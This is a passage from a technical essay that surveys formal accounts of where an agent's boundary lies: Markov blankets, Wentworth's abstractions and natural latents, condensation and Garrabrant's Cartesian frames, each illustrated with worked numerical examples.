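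Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, tries to fill the gap with physics. Fagan's boundary is a closed surface in space, which traces out a tube as time passes. The inside and the outside affect each other only through "ports" on this surface, much as in Critch's definition with both leaks at zero. The agent's boundary is the smallest surface that maximises certain efficiencies, chiefly the goal-directed work done per unit of information irreversibly processed. The framework is speculative (Fagan also explores whether gravity could emerge from it). A more immediate problem is that someone must specify which effects on the world count towards the goal before goal-directed work can be computed. The boundary therefore depends on the goal, whereas we wanted to find the boundary first.

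The condition $I(V;E\mid B)=0$ doesn't determine which side of the boundary is the agent, because it stays the same if we swap $V$ and $E$. So if we attribute beliefs about the weather to the boulder's core, we should also attribute beliefs about the core to the weather. Beck and Ramstead note that the statistics of a blanket encode how the outside responds to the inside as well as the reverse, so in their framework the environment has a policy too.

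Finally, a blanket has to account for every correlation between inside and outside, whether or not it matters. If a stray vibration carries a bit of information through a cell membrane, that counts as just as large a leak as a bit carried by a toxin, even though the vibration is indistinguishable from noise a few cell-widths away.

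## The boundary as an abstraction

In the 2022 AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth argues that an agent is an abstraction and that the Cartesian boundary is the edge of that abstraction, with no counterpart in fundamental physics. His account starts from the observation that details such as a stray vibration in a cell membrane fade with distance.

*Abstraction* here means discarding information about a system while keeping what we need to predict certain other things. In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, Wentworth gives the example of a street map of New York, which leaves out the potholes and water mains but still lets us work out how far Times Square is from the Met. Similarly, a chip designer treats 0.01 volts and 0.02 volts as the same logical zero and accepts an occasional wrong output. These abstractions allow some error, unlike those of pure mathematics.

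### From noise to a boundary

A low-level description of the world has no input or output channels, only particles acting on their neighbours. When two parts of the world are far apart, influence between them has to pass through many noisy intermediate variables, such as air molecules, and the noise wipes out most of the detail. Only some summary of each part therefore affects the other. If one part is the agent and the other is its environment, Wentworth calls the agent's summary the *actions* and the environment's summary the *observations*. Dropping the intermediate variables leaves the textbook picture of an agent with a Cartesian boundary, as a high-level model of a world that has no such boundary at the low level.

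The claim that the low-level description has no channels holds when that description is a list of atoms. A chip has pins and a neuron has synapses, but someone who has only a list of the chip's atoms still has to work out which of them form the pins. The chip also gives off heat and radio waves, so its pins are not the only way it affects its surroundings.

Noise destroys detail only for observers who can't measure everything exactly. Each collision in a gas multiplies any uncertainty about a molecule's velocity. If the uncertainty grows tenfold each time, an observer who starts with 15 correct decimal places has none left after 15 collisions. But if the molecules behave like frictionless billiard balls, no information is destroyed, since anyone who knew their exact final state could run the motion backwards. A later post, *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?*, points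 out that the gas's large-scale behaviour comes to depend on digits further and further back in the starting positions. Probably no observer can measure a real gas exactly. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (Wentworth, 2025) assumes that even a superintelligence would have some uncertainty about its starting state.

Living things also amplify some details. In *E. coli*, the number of phosphate groups on certain sensor molecules tracks whether the sugar concentration is rising or falling. If it is rising, the bacterium swims on; otherwise it stops and tumbles in a random direction. A molecular detail therefore affects where the bacterium goes. A detail that affects distant things belongs in the summary by definition, so the argument still holds, but we can't tell from a system's size how large its summary will be.

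The weakest step is the last one, where the two summaries become "actions" and "observations". The plasma inside one star affects a distant star almost entirely through the first star's total mass, momentum and centre of mass. A star therefore has a boundary of this kind, and its position would count as an action. Wentworth's account allows this, since he treats an agent as a special case of a program running on a computer. His boundary is necessary for an agent but not sufficient, so we need a separate criterion to exclude stars.

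### The smallest sufficient summary

Let $X$ be the complete state of one part and $Y$ the state of the distant part. A summary $f(X)$ is *sufficient* if it predicts $Y$ as well as $X$ does:

$$P(Y\mid X)=P(Y\mid f(X)),\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad I(X;Y\mid f(X))=0.$$

The complete state is a sufficient summary of itself, so the interesting question is how small a summary can get. To find the smallest, we replace each state by the prediction it supports:

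$$f^*(x)=P(Y\mid X=x).$$

The summary $f^*$ merges two states exactly when they give the same probability distribution over $Y$. It is sufficient because it keeps the prediction itself. If $g$ is any other sufficient summary, two states with the same value of $g$ give the same prediction, so they also have the same value of $f^*$. We can therefore compute $f^*$ from $g$, which means no sufficient summary discards more than $f^*$ does.

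$f^*$ can be any function of the variables in the original description, such as an average over a billion molecules, whereas a Markov blanket is a set of those variables.

The exact version is fragile, though, because $f^*$ distinguishes two states even if their predictions differ only in the ninth decimal place, and in a real system almost every pair of states may differ that much. In practice we have to accept some leftover information and look for a small $f$ with $I(X;Y\mid f(X))\le\varepsilon$. We have to choose $\varepsilon$, and several equally small summaries may meet the same tolerance.

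### A laptop with a noisy fan

Wentworth illustrates this with a laptop running a two-line program that sets $x$ to 12 and prints $5x+3$. The user sees the number 63 but not the voltages, registers or machine code that produced it.

Suppose the laptop's internal state consists of 1,000 bits, each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability as far as the user knows. Eight of them appear on the screen without error. One more bit affects the speed of the fan, which the user hears from across the room and misjudges 40% of the time. The other 991 have no effect on the user. The user then receives

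$$8+\big(1-H(0.4)\big)=8+(1-0.971)\approx 8.03\text{ bits}.$$

The exact smallest summary sorts the $2^{1000}$ possible internal states into 512 classes, one for each combination of the eight screen bits and the fan bit. If we drop the fan bit, 256 classes remain and we lose 0.03 bits, or 0.4% of what reaches the user. For most purposes it is reasonable to say that the screen is the laptop's output and the fan noise is a leak. (Critch's exfiltration measures a similar quantity, one time step at a time.)

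But a user who listens for longer can learn more. Suppose the fan bit stays the same while the user makes 101 independent judgements of the noise and goes with the majority. The majority is wrong only about 2% of the time, so the user gets at least 0.85 bits of information about the fan bit. If that bit is part of an encryption key, the leak matters a great deal. Whether the fan noise belongs among the laptop's actions therefore depends on who is listening and for how long.

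### Uncertain inputs and a movable edge

In the textbook loop, an observation is the signal that reaches the agent. In Wentworth's model, it is a summary of the environment, and the agent receives only a noisy version of it. For the thermostat, the observation is the fact that the room is cold, and the thermometer reading is the incoming data. A controller that gets the reading "cold" is 90% sure of the observation. Wentworth's "observation" is closer to the hidden state in a POMDP than to what a POMDP calls an observation.

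If we keep the usual meaning and define the input as the incoming data, we have to decide where the data come in. In a person, that could be at the eye, the photoreceptors or the optic nerve. The low-level variables at these places are different, but they carry much the same information about distant objects. Moving the boundary from one place to another changes the incoming data but hardly changes the summary of the environment, so the high-level model stays the same.

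This improves on the Markov blanket. The thermometer reading and the voltage in the wire behind it were competing choices of blanket for the thermostat, but here both give the same summary of the room. This depends on the two stages carrying the same information. In Jiang's example, the preprocessing step merged two situations with different rewards, so moving the boundary past it would also change the summary.

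The boundary between agent and environment is sharper on the output side. The high-level model includes the agent's actions but not its incoming data, so changing what counts as an action changes the model. There is also a natural criterion for drawing the boundary on this side, since we can count as part of the agent whatever it assumes it controls when it plans. This allows some flexibility, as a driver may treat the car as part of herself until she parks it. But we can apply the criterion only to systems we already know to be planning, so we can't use it to determine from a list of a bacterium's molecules whether the bacterium plans anything.

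### The Telephone Theorem

In later work, Wentworth studies which information survives being passed on many times. *The Telephone Theorem* is named after the party game in which players whisper a message down a line. Let $M_0$ be the original message and $M_1, M_2,\ldots$ the later versions, each depending only on the one before. In a physical system, the $M$'s are nested Markov blankets around a source, such as successive layers of air around a hot toaster.

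No step can add information about the source, so

$$I(M_0;M_1)\ge I(M_0;M_2)\ge I(M_0;M_3)\ge\cdots\ge 0.$$

A sequence that never rises and never goes below zero must approach a limit, so each step eventually loses almost nothing. In the long run, information is therefore either almost perfectly conserved from one step to the next or completely lost.

If each player passes on a bit correctly nine times in ten, 0.53 bits remain after one step, 0.08 after five and 0.008 after ten. If they err only once in a thousand times, the loss is slower, with 0.013 bits left after a thousand steps. But if the players always pass on the length of the message correctly, that information is never lost.

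In a conversation, a layer that separates the source from the future has to include the speaker's memory. A listener who misses a word can ask for it again a month later, and the speaker can repeat it because their memory held it in the meantime.

What does perfect conservation require? If $M_n$ and $M_{n+1}$ hold exactly the same information about the source, they must give the same prediction of it whenever they occur together. Write $f_n(M_n)$ for the prediction $P(M_0\mid M_n)$, which is the smallest sufficient summary again. Then

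$$f_n(M_n)=f_{n+1}(M_{n+1})\quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

Wentworth calls this a *deterministic constraint*. In a sealed box of gas, the energy, the number of molecules and the volume satisfy such constraints from one moment to the next, and these are the variables physicists use to describe the gas.

The equality may also hold only in the limit. Suppose someone cuts a piece of string to match another, throws away the original and repeats the process with the copy, making an independent error of 1 mm (standard deviation) each time. After 100 rounds, the error has grown to 10 mm. Now suppose they cut two new strings to match each old one in every round. Each string's error still grows as before, but the number of strings doubles each round, so their average length preserves information about the original. The error in that average is 0.71 mm after one round, 0.87 mm after two, and never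 exceeds 1 mm.

A commenter on the post wrote, in an "uncharitable summary", that keeping the prediction is enough to predict $M_0$ from $M_n$, and that uncertainty can't grow forever. The first claim is close to a tautology, as the derivation of $f^*$ shows. The commenter also noted that the post proves the result for exact conservation and gives no precise statement for information that converges slowly, which is the usual case.

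The last criticism matters most for the boundary. The theorem describes what we need to know about a *distant layer* to predict the source, whereas an agent's actions are what we need to know about the *source* to predict distant things. These two summaries can differ even though mutual information is the same in both directions.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work with summaries that we can read off from either end. Take several observed parts of the world, $X_1,\ldots,X_n$, and a latent variable $\Lambda$, meaning one that we don't observe directly but use to explain the others. There are two conditions:

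- *Mediation*: the parts are independent of one another given $\Lambda$.
- *Redundancy*: each part on its own determines $\Lambda$. In the approximate version, $H(\Lambda\mid X_i)\le\varepsilon$ for every $i$.

A latent variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any chunk with enough molecules gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and once we know the temperature, the detailed state of one chunk barely helps us predict the state of a distant one.

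Many systems have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if the parts satisfy a deterministic constraint, $f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$, and are independent once we know its value. The thermostat has no exact natural latent. A cold or warm room can occur with either thermometer reading, so the only quantity we can read off from both the room and the reading with certainty is a constant, and conditioning on a constant does not make the two independent. If we use the reading as the latent variable, mediation is exact, but knowing whether the room is cold or warm still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the reading. The theory depends on some combinations of values having a probability of zero or close to it, as the discussion under an earlier post, *Natural Latents: The Math*, makes clear. For example, if one chunk of gas is at 10 °C, the probability of measuring 20 °C in the next must be tiny.

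The main theorem is that a mediator determines every redundant variable. Suppose $\Lambda$ mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$, and we can compute another variable $\Lambda'$ from either of them. Once we know $\Lambda$, anything computed from $X_1$ is independent of anything computed from $X_2$. But $\Lambda'$ is both, so given $\Lambda$ it is independent of itself. Only a constant can be, so $\Lambda$ fixes the value of $\Lambda'$. With errors allowed, the result becomes

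$$H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)\;\le\;I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)+H(\Lambda'\mid X_1)+H(\Lambda'\mid X_2).$$

Wentworth and Lorell prove it with diagrams, and *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a shorter algebraic proof.

Their numerical example uses a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes the median (in effect, whether heads or tails was more common), and then flips it another 1,000 times. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias is an exact mediator. The median of the first batch is almost redundant, because the second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of fair, which make up 6% of the possibilities. The general form of the theorem bounds the uncertainty about the median, given the bias,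 at 0.12 bits. The bound falls to 0.058 bits if we use the fact that the first batch determines its own median exactly.

The median is not a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate between the batches. Batches from coins that land heads 60% and 90% of the time will almost surely have the same median, but someone who has seen 900 heads in the first batch expects about 900 in the second. The exact bias does mediate, but its later decimal places can't be determined from any batch. To get an approximate natural latent, one has to blur the bias slightly. The observed frequency over all the flips would not work, because anyone who knows it and every flip but one can work out the missing flip. *Natural Latents: The Math* instead draws a random value from the probability distribution for the bias given the data, which adds just enough noise to hide the last digits.

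The main theorem implies that a natural latent is the smallest mediator (every other mediator determines it) and the largest redundant variable (it determines every other redundant variable). Two natural latents over the same parts must determine each other, so they are the same variable with different labels.

Suppose Alice and Bob make identical predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, but each explains the connection between them with a different latent variable. If Alice's is a natural latent, the theorem guarantees that Bob's variable can be translated into hers, meaning that hers is a function of his, whichever one he uses. No other kind of latent gives this guarantee, because Bob could use $X_1$ itself, which trivially screens itself off from $X_2$, or he could use $X_2$. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's variable must therefore be a function of each of them, which is the redundancy condition.

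So if an agent's output is a natural latent, observers who agree about the low-level predictions will also agree about the output. A good account of a goal would also need this sort of agreement between analysts. The theorem doesn't show that real minds use natural latents, but Wentworth and Lorell offer indirect evidence that they do. Small children learn words from a few examples, and different neural networks develop similar internal representations. We would expect this convergence if natural latents were common, but the evidence is also compatible with other explanations, such as similar training data.

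### Why a boundary needs two summaries

An agent's boundary is not, in general, a natural latent between the agent and its environment. Let $A$, the actions, be the smallest sufficient summary of the agent's state for predicting the environment, and let $O$, the observations, be the smallest sufficient summary of the environment for predicting the agent. Both are mediators, so each determines any natural latent $\Lambda$ that exists. $\Lambda$ is also a mediator, and we can compute it from the agent's state alone, so it is a sufficient summary of the agent and determines $A$. By the same reasoning, it determines $O$. An exact natural latent can therefore exist only if $A$ and $O$ determine each other, which would make the actions and the observations the same variable.

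The inputs and outputs of anything we would call an agent usually differ. Suppose a laptop's user presses one of 32 equally likely keys, which takes 5 bits to specify, and the laptop displays 8 bits that don't depend on the key. Before the exchange, the laptop has no record of the key and the user doesn't know what will appear, so we couldn't read all 13 bits from either side alone.

The approach works better if we separate the two directions in time. The 8 screen bits are a natural latent between the laptop now and the user a moment later. We can recover them from either the laptop's memory or what the user saw, and the mediation error is the 0.03 bits from the fan. The 5 keyboard bits are a natural latent between the user now and the laptop later. The boundary consists of these two variables, and the direction in which each travels determines whether it is an action or an observation.

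The transcript of the laptop's exchange with the user could be a single natural latent between their complete histories, since both histories contain it. But we couldn't tell which entries were actions without also knowing the direction of influence.

### What "far away" leaves open

Wentworth defines "far away" by the nested blankets of the Telephone Theorem, not by physical distance. In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, asks about a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth agrees that the abstraction depends on the direction in which one draws the layers. He adds that other versions don't use nested layers and instead treat the episode as information shared by the whole cone of air that the signal fills. Either way, the house has a different output for each group of distant observers, just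 as the laptop has one output for a casual user and another for an eavesdropper.

The division of the world into parts is also an assumption. Alice and Bob have to agree on $X_1$ and $X_2$ before the theorem applies. A reply under *Natural Latents: The Math* suggests starting from small cells of space and time, since physical influence is local and an agent's sensors have definite locations. That seems sensible for a bacterium, but we would still have to work out which cells make up the bacterium, and 100 cells already allow about $10^{30}$ subsets. For a market whose traders live on different continents, or a neural network in which every unit in one layer acts on every unit in the next, distance in space is not much help.

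Another exchange in the same discussion is about doughnuts sampled from three boxes. The ratio of big to small doughnuts is the same in all three boxes, but only two have the same ratio of vanilla to chocolate, so the three samples have no natural latent. If we split each doughnut into its size and its flavour, the sizes do have one. But nearly everything in the world is slightly correlated with everything else, so some such split is almost always available, even for an arbitrary collection of tyres, trees and philosophy papers. If the method can find an abstraction in anything, we learn little from finding one, just as we learn little from fitting a utility function to a system if we can fit one to any rock.

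A copy of the agent causes a different problem. Suppose someone cloned the laptop's memory last week and sent the second machine to another country. No signal passes between the two, but we can now infer all 1,000 bits of the second from the state of the first, because both inherited them from a common source. With the copy in the environment, the smallest sufficient summary of the first laptop is its whole memory, so the abstraction can discard nothing. *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* treats copies as a problem for decision theory, to be addressed once a theory of abstraction exists. But in this example the problem seems to arise earlier, when we decide what the boundary is. One could exclude correlations that come from a shared past and count only what the agent influences from now on, but that would require a causal notion of relevance in place of mutual information.

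*Embedded Agency via Abstraction* says that a suitable theory must relate causal models. An agent that plans with a map needs the map to predict correctly what its actions would do in the territory. The map may also change the territory, as when an app recommends a quiet road and fills it with traffic. In such cases, the map may stop predicting well once people act on it.

The same post acknowledges that some questions require looking inside the agent. If parts of an agent have goals of their own, we can't treat the whole agent as a black box that produces actions. For example, a company's customer only needs to see the invoice, but the invoice doesn't show that the sales and finance departments disagreed about the price.

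### Summaries that predict their own future

Wentworth's summary of an agent has to predict the environment, but not what the agent will do next. The eight bits on the screen fully describe the present display to the user, but the next display may depend on any of the hidden bits.

Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, study summaries that predict themselves. Let $X_t$ be the detailed state of a system at time $t$ and $Z_t$ the summary of it. The summary has *informational closure* if the details would not improve a prediction of its future. For a system whose next state depends only on its present state, we can write this as

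$$I(Z_{t+1};X_t\mid Z_t)=0.$$

A counter steps through 0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0. Whether the number is odd or even is a closed summary, since it alternates at each step. A summary that records only whether the number is 0 isn't closed, because a nonzero number could be 3, which is followed by 0, or it could be 1 or 2, which aren't. When all four numbers are equally likely, knowing the exact number would give an average of 0.69 more bits per step about whether the next number is 0.

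*Causal closure* concerns control instead of prediction. The review *Emergence* (2025) gives the example of a programmer who changes a computer's behaviour by editing the software, without knowing the paths of single electrons. *Computational closure* uses an ε-machine, which groups together all the pasts that lead to the same predictions of the future. This is the construction of $f^*$ again, with the past as $X$ and the future as $Y$. Roughly, a summary has computational closure if its own ε-machine is a simplified version of the detailed system's ε-machine. According to *Emergence*, Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent and that both are more demanding than computational closure.

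Rosas and colleagues ask when it is reasonable to say that two organisms of the same species run the same software. Theoretical biologists have often regarded causal closure as necessary but not sufficient for life. The paper explores what follows if causal closure is sufficient for something to count as software, as the four-number counter then would. Calling something software is a weaker claim than calling it alive or an agent.

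Closure and relevance at a distance are different properties, and an agent model seems to need both. The screen bits are relevant to the user, but they aren't closed because they don't determine later screens by themselves. A counter inside the laptop that never affects the screen is closed but irrelevant to the user. To describe the laptop as a policy with memory, we need a summary that includes the screen and whatever internal state determines later screens. This summary will generally be larger than Wentworth's list of actions and smaller than the complete state.

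### The gaps in the 2025 update

In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth describes natural latents as arguably the only rigorous foothold on the problem of abstraction so far, and lists what he and Lorell still can't do. One item, closely related to closure, is that natural latents may identify the variables that belong in a high-level law, such as the pressure and temperature of a gas, but don't give the law. The theory also determines what information a summary must contain, but not how to represent it. Temperature in degrees and its logarithm are equally natural latents, though one may be much easier to work with.

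Another gap is in going from the high-level description back to the low-level one. Nobody has a general and efficient method for using the temperature of a gas to generate a realistic arrangement of molecules in one small region of it. The molecules in the region depend on those just outside it, so we would have to generate a realistic arrangement of those first, which is the same problem again.

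The update also asks why so many technical descriptions, from circuit diagrams to dependency graphs, consist of boxes and lines. If all natural high-level descriptions had this form, we would know a lot about what to look for in a bacterium. One commenter suggests a less exciting reason, which is that people can't keep track of many interacting causes, so they draw diagrams only where a few boxes are enough. To explain why methanol freezes at −98 °C and not −96 °C, people run a simulation instead of drawing a diagram.

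Another approach by Wentworth and Lorell starts from minds instead of physical systems. They would like to train neural networks on real-world data, find out how patterns in the data become part of a network, and use this to learn which abstractions the world contains. The update describes this work as wide open. Another commenter thinks the whole programme generalises too quickly from a few examples and lumps together things as different as a particular tree and the concept of a tree. The complaint has some merit, since much of the argument relies on the gas and the biased coin, which are both unusually uniform, while an agent is made of parts that do different jobs.

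### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* allows for this kind of structure. Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), compares its aims and methods to those of natural latents. The follow-up, *Condensation and relevance*, explains the name by contrast with compression, which squeezes all the information together. Condensation also reduces the size, but it sorts the information into separate droplets, so that we can answer a typical question by looking at only a few of them.

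Condensation allows a latent variable for every subset of the observations, instead of one behind all of them. Together, the latents that contribute to an observation must determine it completely. The score for a group of observations is the total entropy of the latents that contribute to anything in the group. This score can't be lower than the entropy of the group itself, and in a perfect condensation the two are equal for every group.

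Suppose Ann's diary records whether it rained and whether Ann was ill, and Bob's diary records whether it rained and whether Bob was ill. The three facts are independent, with even odds, so each diary contains 2 bits and the pair contains 3. If we put all three facts into one latent behind both diaries, Ann's diary scores 3, which is 1 too many. If we treat Ann's diary as given and add whatever is new in Bob's, Ann's scores 2, as it should, but Bob's scores 3 because its score includes Ann's illness. If we use one latent for the rain, behind both diaries, and a separate latent for each illness, each diary scores 2 and the pair scores 3, which matches the number of bits they contain.

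The rain is also a natural latent here. Suppose instead that one diary records the rain, a second records the rain and a football result, and a third records only the result. Nothing appears in all three, so no natural latent exists over the three. Condensation can still describe this case, using the rain as a latent shared by the first two diaries and the football result as a latent shared by the last two.

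Gillen and Chiang (2026) relate condensation to natural latents in *A summary of condensation*. Any natural latent gives a simple condensation with at most twice the error. Conversely, a condensation gives a weak natural latent for every group of observations, which we can recover from all but one of the observations, though perhaps not from each alone. It becomes an ordinary natural latent when no smaller subset of the group shares anything of its own. A matching agreement theorem shows that if two people each find a perfect condensation of the same data, any latent in one, together with all the broader latents above it, determines the corresponding bundle in the other. Kirchner (2026) puts the claim more boldly in *Elementary condensation*, as the idea that there is a right answer to what the concepts in some data are.

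Condensation is attractive for describing boundaries because it could keep several levels at once. A cell's state might contribute to a few of its neighbours, an organ's state to many cells, and an animal's state to everything around it. We could then look inside a system without losing the summary of the whole.

However, the levels have to be far enough apart. *Research directions in condensation* (2026) describes conditions under which two condensations should still match latent for latent when they are only approximate, but its fully worked example is artificial (each observation is the sum of two rolls of biased dice). The difficult case is a tree and one of its branches, because we can treat the tree's rough shape as a variable in its own right only if we can recover it from a sample that misses the branch. If the branch is so large that missing it would mislead us about the tree, the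 two latents mix.

A random walk has structure at every scale, so it never separates cleanly. One person might summarise it by recording its position at the midpoint, then at the quarter points, and so on, while another might choose slightly different points. Their variables don't correspond one to one, although a few of one person's variables nearly determine each of the other's. The post asks whether a closer correspondence is possible, and whether similar results hold for a magnet near its critical temperature, where patches of aligned atoms contain smaller patches of the same shape. The theory doesn't settle whether organisms, with their molecules, organelles, cells and tissues, are more like the tree with small branches or the magnet.

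## The boundary as a chosen way of dividing possible worlds

Markov blankets, natural latents and condensation are all attempts to find structure already present in a system. In Scott Garrabrant's theory of *Cartesian frames*, whoever describes the system chooses the boundary. The theory describes what an agent can do and know under each choice, and how the agents that result from different choices are related.

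*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) starts from a set $W$ of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over $W$ is a triple $C=(A,E,\cdot)$, where $A$ is a set of options for the agent, $E$ is a set of options for the environment, and $\cdot$ is a function that maps each pair $(a,e)$ to a world $a\cdot e$. If both sets are finite, the frame is a table with a row for each agent option, a column for each environment option and a world in each cell, like the payoff table of a two-player game with worlds in place of payoffs. Mathematicians already knew these structures as *Chu spaces*, but interpreting them as agents is new.

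The definition doesn't mention sensors, motors or time. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) avoids calling the rows "actions", because a row is a way the agent could be and may contain a whole plan for responding to events. Garrabrant hopes to derive inputs, outputs and time from the pattern of worlds in the table.

### An umbrella in the rain

Suppose it will either rain or be sunny, and a person who can't see the weather decides whether to carry an umbrella. There are four possible worlds:

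| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | *ur* | *us* |
| no umbrella | *nr* | *ns* |

A property of the world is a set $S$ of worlds, such as "the person has an umbrella", which is $\{ur,us\}$. The agent can *ensure* $S$ if some row lies entirely inside $S$, and *prevent* $S$ if some row lies entirely outside it. It *controls* $S$ if it can do both. Here the agent controls whether it has an umbrella. It can ensure the weaker property "there is an umbrella or it is raining", but can't prevent it, because it may rain even if the agent leaves the umbrella at home.

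Controlled properties take the place of outputs, and they include the consequences of what the agent does. A speaker controls both the movement of her mouth and the words she says, so we don't have to decide which of them is her output.

Observation is harder to define. The agent can *observe* $S$ if, for every pair of rows $a_0$ and $a_1$, there is a row $a$ that copies $a_0$ when $S$ holds and $a_1$ when it doesn't:

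$$a\cdot e=\begin{cases}a_0\cdot e&\text{if }a\cdot e\in S\\ a_1\cdot e&\text{if }a\cdot e\notin S\end{cases}\qquad\text{for every }e\in E.$$

In the table above, observing rain would require a row that contains *ur* and *ns*, for carrying the umbrella only if it rains. There is no such row, so the agent observes nothing except trivial properties that hold in every world or in none. If the person can look outside first, we add two rows:

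| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | *ur* | *us* |
| no umbrella | *nr* | *ns* |
| umbrella only in rain | *ur* | *ns* |
| umbrella only in sun | *nr* | *us* |

Now every combination is available, and the agent observes whether it is raining. It also controls whether the umbrella matches the weather. We can treat the last two rows as policies built from the first two, or we can equally well treat "match the weather" and "do the opposite" as the basic options and "always carry it" as the conditional policy. Garrabrant deliberately favours neither reading.

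Observation in this sense is all or nothing, as Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, points out in his summary of the theory for the Alignment Newsletter. If the agent lacks even one of the conditional policies, it doesn't observe the property. For example, the thermostat whose thermometer is right nine times in ten has a controller with four options, one for each way of setting the heater according to the reading. The controller observes the reading, which carries 0.53 bits of information about whether the room is cold. But it doesn't observe whether the room is cold, because none of its options would turn the heater on in every cold room and leave it off in every warm one.

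*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* mentions a weaker notion, in which an agent can *distinguish* two properties that together don't cover all possible worlds. The controller can distinguish "cold with a correct reading" from "warm with a correct reading". Garrabrant sets this version aside, although it looks closer to what real sensors provide.

### Why an agent can't observe what it controls

In the larger table, the agent controls whether it has an umbrella. If it could also observe this, the table would need a row for the policy "if I have an umbrella, do as the no-umbrella row does; if I don't, do as the umbrella row does". That row has no possible entry in the rain column. If the entry were a world with an umbrella, the policy would require it to be *nr*, which has none. If it were a world without an umbrella, the policy would require it to be *ur*, which has one. Adding rows therefore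 cannot let the agent observe whether it has an umbrella.

The same contradiction arises whenever one column contains both a world in $S$ and a world outside it, so an observable property must hold in every world of a column or in none of them. Shah says this means that all the control over an observable property must be in the environment, though he notes that Garrabrant might not accept that wording. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. In the smaller table, the weather is the same throughout each column, yet the agent still can't observe it.

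To control $S$, the agent needs one row entirely inside $S$ and another entirely outside it. Every column crosses both rows, so it contains worlds inside and outside $S$, and $S$ isn't observable. The theorem requires only that the environment have at least one option. If there were no columns, every row would be both inside and outside every property, and an agent with at least one option would trivially control and observe everything.

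If an agent can both observe and ensure a property, the property holds in every cell of the table, so it is inevitable.

An agent with a single option observes everything, since there is only one row to copy. An agent whose environment has a single option can bring about any world in the table but observes nothing of interest. These extreme cases can seem counterintuitive. Garrabrant replies that in a theory of choices, the closest thing to an input is whatever the agent can make its choices depend on. An agent with too much power could always act to make its own observation false.

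A more troubling example adds a third column, in which a meteor destroys the Earth before the person is born. Every row then contains the meteor world $m$. The agent can't prevent any property that includes $m$ or ensure any property that excludes it, so it no longer controls anything, including whether it has an umbrella. It also "observes" the meteor, because all the rows agree in that column, even though the agent never exists in that world. We can restore control by *assuming* there is no meteor, which deletes the column. Or we can treat what the agent can ensure as its outputs, since it can still ensure that if there is no meteor, it has an umbrella.

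But something could destroy any real agent before it acts. If we include every such possibility in the table, no agent controls anything, so someone has to decide which possibilities to ignore. Critch's leakage measures give a small number for a small failure, whereas in a Cartesian frame an agent either controls something or doesn't.

### When two frames are the same

If two rows have the same world in every column, the difference between them doesn't matter to the agent. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) therefore treats two frames as equivalent if they match, up to relabelling, once we delete duplicate rows and columns.

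Duplicates often appear when we stop recording some detail. In the paper's example, a person can ask for chocolate or not, and the kitchen may have only an orange, only an apple, or either of these along with chocolate. If the worlds record which snack the person gets, the four columns are all different. If the worlds record only how much the person enjoys it, 2 for any fruit and 3 for chocolate, the orange and apple columns become identical, and so do the two columns with chocolate. Four columns reduce to two:

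| | fruit only | fruit and chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| ask for chocolate | 2 | 3 |
| don't ask | 2 | 2 |

### A team, a player and a hand

A set of worlds can have many frames over it, and their agents may overlap. Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish two ways one agent can be a *subagent* of another.

An *additive* subagent faces the same environment as the larger agent but has fewer options. In one example, a driver can take the seaside road, which she rates 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sun, or the highway, which she rates 5 in any weather. She then discovers a country road that she rates 6 in any weather. The driver with two roads is an additive subagent of the driver with three. Similarly, a driver who has promised not to use the country road is an additive subagent of herself before the promise.

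A *multiplicative* subagent is like one member of a team. Suppose a function $f(x,y,z)$ determines the world, where $x$ is the player's choice, $y$ is her teammates' choice and $z$ is everything else. The team's frame has a row for each pair $(x,y)$ and a column for each $z$. The player's frame has a row for each $x$ and a column for each pair $(y,z)$, so her teammates are part of her environment.

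We can also divide the player herself. Suppose her hand has 2 options, the rest of her body 3, her teammates 4, and the opposing side and the pitch together 5. If each combination leads to a different world, there are 120 worlds. The team's frame arranges them in 24 rows and 5 columns, the player's in 6 rows and 20 columns, and the hand's in 2 rows and 60 columns. All three tables contain the same worlds, and nothing in the mathematics makes any one table the right one.

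The general definition of a subagent covers both an agent restricted by a commitment and a member of a team. A subagent plays a game whose outcomes are the larger agent's options, and the resulting option combines with the environment to produce a world. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this relation always splits into two steps. The larger agent first commits to choosing from some of its options, and the subagent is then one member of the team that makes up this restricted agent. The relation is also transitive, so if a hand is a subagent of a player and the player is a subagent of her team, the hand is a subagent of the team.

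When possible worlds are described coarsely, the frames of a team's members may not determine the team's frame. In Shah's example, Alice and Bob can each press a red button. If the worlds record only whether anyone pressed it, the team controls whether the button is pressed, but Alice can only ensure a press, because Bob may press it even if she doesn't. Bob's frame is identical to hers. We can't tell from these two frames whether a third person might also press the button, so we can't recover the team's frame. We can recover it if the worlds record who pressed the button.

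### Coarser and finer worlds

We can describe worlds more coarsely by applying a function $p$, which sends each detailed world in $W$ to a less detailed one in $V$, to every cell of the table. The rows and columns stay the same. Suppose a detailed world has property $S$ if and only if its coarse version has property $T$. If we know what the agent can do about $S$, what can we say about $T$, and vice versa?

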